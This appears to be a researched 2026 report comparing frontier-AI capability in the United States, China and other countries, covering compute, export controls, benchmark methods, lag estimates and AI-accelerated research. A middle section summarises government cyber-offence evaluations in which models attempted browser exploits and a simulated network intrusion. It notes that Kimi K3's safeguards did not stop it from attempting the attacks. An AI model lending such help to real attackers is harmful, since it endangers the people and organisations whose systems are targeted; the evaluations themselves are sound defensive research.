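# The Gap in Frontier AI Between the United States and Other Countries

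## Frontier AI and the countries that lack it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can write, program, translate, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, and other companies build products on it. In 2026 the leading models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, all from American companies. Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are some months behind. No company in any other country has a model at that level, although people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026).

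In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states". A dependent state has to get its best AI from one of those two countries, even if it is rich and well armed and has many good engineers.

The frontier is awkward to define in law because it moves. California's Senate Bill 53 defines it by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. It treated France and Canada as boundary cases because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models but, by outside estimates, were both still below the threshold at the end of July 2026. More developers will cross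 a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper, so a French model that crosses it in 2028 could still be far behind the best models.

### What goes into a frontier model

To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through it and adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports that leading training runs use tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and take more than 100 days. The developer then needs more computing power, or compute, to run the model for users.

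Chips are the input that the fewest countries can supply. American companies design most of them. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC of Taiwan makes virtually every leading AI chip, and its American expansion began operating only in 2025. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data fast enough, and the leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Firms such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States then package and test the chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Europe, Japan and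 South Korea also supply optics, measuring equipment, wafers and materials.

The United States therefore cannot make a frontier chip by itself. It still has more leverage than its suppliers, partly because American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so the Dutch government does not always decide alone where a Dutch machine goes. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, but *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so even rich buyers in other countries may have to wait.

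Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share at about 90%. The estimates probably differ partly because Epoch AI counts chips by location, while Woodward and Rogoyski count them by who controls them, and American companies run many data centres abroad. Five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

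Counts of data centres are a poor guide to a country's AI capacity because they ignore size. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, which would make Germany a larger AI power than China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had three of the 60 or so largest AI sites running or under construction in July 2026, and that the United States had most of the others.

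At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak electricity use. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so power probably limits it less than any other physical input.

China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, but the most talented tend to go to the United States, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though more of them still live there than in any other country.

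Of all the inputs, training data depends least on a developer's country, because a developer anywhere can collect text from the public web. But leading researchers say that developers have already used up the good human writing there. Some companies now pay for text they cannot collect, which gives the richest developers an advantage here too. Amazon, for example, licensed articles from the *New York Times* in May 2025.

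### The figures by country

Two measures from Stanford HAI turn up in most discussions of the gap.

| Country | Notable AI models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 285.9 |
| China | 35 | 12.4 |
| South Korea | 8 | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5.9 |
| France | 1 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 1 | 4.3 |
| Singapore | 1 | 1.8 |

The model counts come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or is highly cited, among other criteria. The first edition of the 2026 report listed 50 models from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. South Korea's science ministry asked for a recheck, and Stanford HAI agreed to raise the Korean count to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. The ministry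 now cites the revised figures of 59, 35 and eight. Since one ministry's query could add three models, the count must depend a good deal on which models the compilers have come across.

A place on the list is also weak evidence of a model's quality. By August 2026, South Korea was the only country besides the United States and China with any model on that year's list, according to *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. Brookings calls the Korean results striking given the resources behind them, but does not rate the models as equal to the best American and Chinese ones.

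The 23-to-one ratio between American and Chinese investment compares private financing, such as venture capital, for AI start-ups that have raised more than $1.5 million. It leaves out China's government guidance funds, which are state-initiated investment pools that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI warns that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending for that reason. Including these funds would narrow the gap considerably but not reverse it, since their 24-year total is less than one year of American private investment. The ratio also leaves out what established companies spend from their own funds. Brookings expects capital spending by the five big American firms to pass $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

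### Three ways to get a model

Most foreign users rent access to frontier models. They send a request over the internet to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and get an answer, while the model's weights stay in the data centre. This kind of access, through a programming interface, was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 47 of the 102 notable models that Stanford HAI counted.

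The developer can interrupt the service by closing an account or withdrawing from a country. A cloud company could also interrupt it, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government with authority over any of these companies can order it to stop providing the service, and in June 2026 an American directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Segal suggests that a company might also choose to cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content moderation, though he gives no example.

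The second route is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on one's own machines, where nobody can take it back. South Korean developers use this route heavily. They published 1,845 models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports that 49.3% of these started from a Chinese model, 35.9% from an American one and 14.9% from a Korean one. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2%, according to 李 and 唐 (2026), in *韩智库报告*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. They also report that none of 102 Korean companies in a survey said they used Chinese AI services, so the AI that developers experiment with may differ greatly from the AI that firms formally buy.

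The supplier of an open-weight model still controls future versions. People in the Korean industry worry that a Chinese developer could change its licence terms or stop publishing new versions, or that political tension could restrict use. A country left with last year's weights would still have a working model, but the model would fall further behind with each new release elsewhere. The country would also need hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual weights). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which would require a cluster of imported AI chips.

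A country can also build its own model. South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into a state-backed project from 2027, with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia chips and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government calls it a frontier project, but the project's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Japan's Noetra consortium, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of roughly 27,500 Nvidia chips.

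A country that builds its own model owns the weights, so no foreign company can switch them off, as it could with a rented model. But the American government can still refuse an export licence for the chips whenever the country needs new hardware. In 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on sales of one Nvidia chip to China, which it later reversed.

### Which countries depend on whom

China produces frontier AI but still relies on foreign suppliers for its best chips and memory. The United States similarly depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but these suppliers are friendly and it has more ways to pressure them.

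Allied middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia, are the best placed of the dependent states. They have security ties to Washington and have usually been able to buy American models on ordinary commercial terms, and some of them make things that the American industry needs. The term "middle power" usually covers only advanced or large economies outside the two producers, but Schwab and colleagues apply it to any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and has some influence as a market or rule-maker, including Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil.

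India and the Gulf monarchies have no mutual defence treaty with the United States that would make a promise of access more believable. But India has a large market, the Gulf monarchies have energy and capital, and all of them can deal with both producers. Segal counts them among the middle AI powers because each hopes for an advantage in some part of the supply chain. Russia and Iran are also outside the American alliances but are in a much harder position, since American sanctions and export controls already deny them the best chips.

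Poorer countries have little of the hardware for frontier AI and little bargaining power. They can write laws, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties on model providers that are among the most demanding in the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied. But the companies these laws would cover build their models elsewhere, where neither government can license or tax them.

Some cases, such as Google DeepMind, fit none of these groups well. DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. Stanford HAI counts its work as Google's, and credits Google with 14 notable models in 2025 and Britain with one. Epoch AI presumes that DeepMind runs mostly on Alphabet's compute. The British government can regulate DeepMind's activities in its London offices, but that does not give the government the chips or a copy of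 the model weights.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the activities of companies headquartered in a country from the activities that take place there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. They argue that neither headquarters nor local activity is enough to give a government control. Taiwan makes the chips for nearly every frontier model but has no frontier developer. France has Mistral, which trains its own models but increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

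How much this reliance matters depends first on whether it lasts. The best AI may stay in the hands of two countries, or cheaper chips, open weights and imitation may spread it. If it stays concentrated, the next questions are how that would affect the wealth, security and independence of other countries, and whether the two countries could share it under agreed rules, on terms the others had reason to trust.

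## How far other countries are behind

The latest estimates of how far China is behind the United States vary widely. In autumn 2026, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported the new figure and quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A day later, Gul (2026) noted in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that commentators were still arguing over whether to count the gap in weeks or months.

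Estimates of the gap differ partly because analysts disagree about the models, but much of the difference comes from which tests they choose and how they convert the scores into a gap.

### Counting the lag in months

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when an American model first reached the score that a foreign model reaches today, and count the time since then. This requires a score that can be used to compare models released years apart. No single test provides one, because new models get nearly everything right on old tests and old models get almost nothing right on new ones.

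Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with this by combining many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers and outsiders test models. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who answered different exam questions. Each model has one capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score is then

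1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the known scores as closely as possible, so two models can get comparable ratings without being tested on all the same benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

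Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data to December 2025. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. GPT-4 had an unusually long lead, staying at the top of the index for about a year. The next-longest lead Epoch AI has recorded lasted a little over three months.

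Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The average lag was three months from 2023 to October 2025. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to a comparison of China and the United States. The four-month figure favors open models because it counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

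The measured gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison, because models are released at intervals. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has 151.6 points, which puts it between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. It came out more than eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025, so either figure could be given as its lag. The uncertainty range around its score, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both American models. A difference of two or three months between published estimates may therefore mean very little.

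### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used a similar statistical method on DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's published results put the model level with American models only two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek's own technical paper acknowledges a lag of about three to six months.

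CAISI's scores on individual benchmarks explain much of the difference.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
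| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model does nearly as well as the others on the well-known public tests in the first three rows. It falls far behind on PortBench, which CAISI has not published, and on a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests. Another is that the unpublished tests are harder, which leaves more room for differences to show than on a benchmark where every model gets 90% or more. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

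CAISI also gives five subjects equal weight, so two-fifths of the result depends on one set of hacking challenges and one set of puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on both. The lag is shorter in science and mathematics. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for some caution, but it chose its benchmarks before it had the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

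### The claim that the gap has "effectively closed"

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index said that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", since the American one led by only 2.7% in March. China Daily repeated this in October. The percentage comes from ratings on Arena, a website where users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The best American model was rated 1,503, which is 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model's 1,464.

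Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If d is the difference, the chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a difference of 39 points, users would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, which is a small but real advantage.

The 2.7% has no such meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each prediction would stay the same, but the percentage would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the percentage would rise to 8.4%. Any percentage calculated from Epoch AI's index has the same problem.

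The 56% reflects only the prompts that Arena's users submit. Both models can handle many everyday prompts, so users may vote based on style. A model could win half the votes and still be much worse at a day-long programming task.

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% may have a better basis. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which covers the company's figure for June, mentions the rise of Chinese models on LiveBench, which scores models from 0 to 100 on questions with known answers. If the percentages compare scores of that kind, they have a meaningful zero, because a model that scores zero got nothing right. The percentages still can't be converted into months, and they shrink as both countries' models approach full marks, however hard the remaining questions are.

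### The tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, gave the strongest support so far to the view that China had caught up. Moonshot reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of 35 benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on preliminary scores.

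The choice of tasks accounts for much of that difference. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to short programming problems and to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Kimi K3 is very good at these. Epoch AI's index also includes FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

None of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks covered cyber security. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran two cyber security tests, which they published in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

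ExploitBench tests how far a model can get towards a working attack on each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. Kimi K3 did not reach that stage on any of the vulnerabilities, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

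The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models. The simulated company has no defenders or alarms, so success does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected firm.

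UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of the American models refuse to help with hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary user, the gap in practical help with hacking may therefore be much smaller than the gap in scores, and Kimi K3 might even be more useful where the American models refuse.

Another British study from the same month suggests that the cyber gap is modest. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on simulated networks. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

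The lag can be narrowing while the difference in ability is very large, because the American models improved so quickly during that lag. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February 2026 on the short tasks. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI has recorded, but GLM-5.2 did not match those.

scaling01 therefore separates two questions: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the follower will need to get to where the leader is now. Published lags nearly always answer the first. For the second, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores and found that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. This is a forecast, and it assumes that the trend holds.

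Each month of lag also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A Chinese developer that has stayed seven months behind throughout is now behind by almost twice as many points.

### What public comparisons miss

Public comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI can place a model on its index only if there are enough public test results, so it warns that its estimates may understate the gap when the leading closed developers hold back their best models. Chinese developers may also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks American companies do so more, because they test for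 safety longer and face uncertain rules on releasing models with dangerous abilities.

A Japanese bank can use only released models, so the gap that matters to it is the one between released models. A defence ministry also has to consider what the American government or the developers can do with a model that nobody else has.

Tuning to benchmarks is also a problem, and it affects more than DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) found that Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on the main tests but brittle in ways that suggested such tuning. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, but CAISI's results for DeepSeek also suggest tuning.

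Average scores can also hide poor reliability. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that capability and reliability are advancing at different rates, and cite Moonshot's own warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. A company would not trust its accounts to a system that finishes the job one time in ten, but such a system could still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by the best closed models.

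But ten attempts take about ten times as much computing as one. A single user may be able to afford this, since UK AISI put the price of one long network attack at $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a whole country, the limit is the number of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because it was short of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. A benchmark measures how well one copy of a model works, but a country's output also depends on how many copies it can run and how fast. Because China has less compute than the United States, it is further behind in output than any of the lags in months suggest.

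Indexes of general ability give little or no credit for leads in particular fields, so they miss some of China's strengths. Gul argues that no single Chinese company may ever beat the American leaders at everything, but that different companies may lead in different fields, as ByteDance has nearly done with its video generator Seedance.

### Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf

There are far fewer measurements for other countries, and most of them are old. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scores 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released six months earlier. OpenAI's o3, released three weeks before Mistral's model, scores 146.8. The French model was also behind China's Qwen3, which Alibaba released a week before it and which scores 139.4. scaling01 leaves Europe out of the comparison, arguing that Europe has the money and talent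 but has shown no serious interest in competing.

Britain is near the frontier only if Google DeepMind counts as British. Epoch AI's data for 2025 list the company under both the United States and the United Kingdom. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model that November.

The United Arab Emirates started early with Falcon-40B, an open-weight model from spring 2023. It scores 103.5 points, against 126.0 for GPT-4, which was released the same season. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It suggests how far behind an early and well-funded programme could be, though it is weak evidence about the country's newer models.

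The evidence for South Korea and Japan is indirect. South Korea's state-backed project aims to match the leading Chinese open models, which are months behind the American ones, so its developers are presumably even further behind. Japan's Noetra consortium is building models for robots and factories, and an index of general ability would be a poor test of them.

Even if a country's own models are a year or more behind, its companies may be able to use models that are closer to the frontier. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights. A Korean or Brazilian company with enough chips can now run the same model as a company in Beijing, and will be months behind the American frontier as long as Chinese developers keep up and keep publishing their weights.

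## Whether the American lead will last

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have been between 4 and 14 months behind the best American ones. More chips and quick copying of American methods would help China catch up. The lead could grow if American companies use their best models to speed up their own research and keep the results to themselves. Forecasters disagree about which of these forces is stronger. They also sometimes misunderstand each other because some measure the gap in months and others in capability, and one can grow while the other shrinks.

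### What a constant lag means

How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year and the follower repeats the leader's progress L years later, the leader always has g^L times as much as the follower.

If a quantity grows 3% a year, roughly the pace of the world economy, a country six months behind has about 1.5% less of it. If the quantity doubles every year, the leader has 1.4 times as much, and if it doubles every quarter, four times as much. The inputs to AI grow very fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the growth of the world's AI compute at 3.3 times a year, so a six-month lead would mean 1.8 times as much compute. "Effective" training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows more than tenfold a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's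 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that rate, a six-month lead means more than three times as much.

The gap in capability can widen even if the lag in time stays the same. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and the follower is six months behind. When the follower has 100 units, the leader has 141. A year later they have 200 and 283, so the difference doubles while the ratio stays the same. If growth then speeds up to doubling every quarter, a six-month lag means the leader has four times as much as the follower, up from 1.4 times. An analyst who measures the lag in months would say that China has kept up since 2023, while one who counts the tasks that only American models can do might say that it is losing ground.

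The formula also gives a rough estimate of the lag that a shortage of chips should cause. If the leader has R times as much compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year on both sides, the lag is log R / log g years. The United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lag would be about ten months. This estimate is crude because it assumes that both countries know the same methods and use the same share of their chips for training, but it is not far from the seven months that Epoch AI measured. It also helps explain why a large difference in chips has produced only a modest lag. Halving China's share would add less than four months. If growth sped up to 100-fold a year in both countries, the lag would fall to five months, even if China's share of chips stayed the same.

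The result is different if only the leader speeds up. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, and the leader starts to progress twice as fast while the follower keeps its old pace. A year later, the follower is where the leader was nine and a half months earlier, so the published lag has grown by only two and a half months. But at its own pace, the follower would need 19 months to reach the leader's current level. The usual measurements would therefore be slow to show that one country was pulling away.

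### Chips, money and export controls

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States accounts for 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, and that its share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker, so it has only about 10% of the compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share will reach about 15% in 2031 and that Europe's will be about 5%.

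| Measure | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 (Segal) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI compute added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Forecast for 2031, by power capacity (Europe 2031) | 69% | 15% | 16% |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend. Power capacity probably overstates China's computing power, because its older chips use more electricity for the same work.

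American export controls explain part of China's small share. They restrict sales to China of the best chips and of the machines and memory it would need to make equally good ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also roughly seven times as powerful, judging by their specifications. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million.

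SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. It fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Memory is the tighter limit for now. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects growing Chinese production to cut this to 11 times by 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte, up from nearly three times today. Multiplied together, these gaps mean Huawei would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it used only Chinese memory. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that to only about 11%.

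China can also smuggle finished chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the AI compute in China. Customs records offer some support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs agencies' figures often differ for innocent reasons, so the mismatch alone would prove little.

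Licensed sales could matter much more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide more than three times as much compute as Huawei's production for the year. CFR wants the export controls to stay for this reason. If its estimate is right, the size of the American lead depends partly on what Washington lets companies sell to China.

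Liao objects in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that comparisons of single chips miss China's strategy of linking many weaker chips with fast connections. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. The strategy shows signs of working. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are starting to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they can get them.

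Better connections let a developer train a larger model, but they do not give the country more chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. It is still a lot of compute for a single training run. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations. If Horinger ran at 40% of its theoretical speed, which may be optimistic, it could perform that many operations in about six months.

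China can therefore probably repeat a frontier training run from 2025 on Huawei's chips. It would struggle to do several such runs at once while also serving users and running the many smaller experiments that precede them. Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, one of the two chip models at Horinger, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of these parts in 2026.

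American companies also have more revenue to spend on chips. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a growing share of it. Epoch AI points out that they cannot keep this up once they have most of the world's compute, and that AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. Growth in the world's supply has also slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

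A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both China and the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China could use this reliance to retaliate if the United States tightened its controls.

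### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can use its best model to write code for experiments, run them and suggest what to try next. If this makes research faster, the developer gets a better model sooner, which makes the next round of research faster still. Followers can do the same with the models they have, so the leader's advantage comes from how much better its internal model is than the best one a follower can get.

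The closest look at this process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

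The estimate is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but research often involves choosing among questions without clear answers. METR also studied a single American company, so its result doesn't show whether Chinese developers gain less from their own models.

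The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's two figures if the 80% is a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

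Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. All the group's forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

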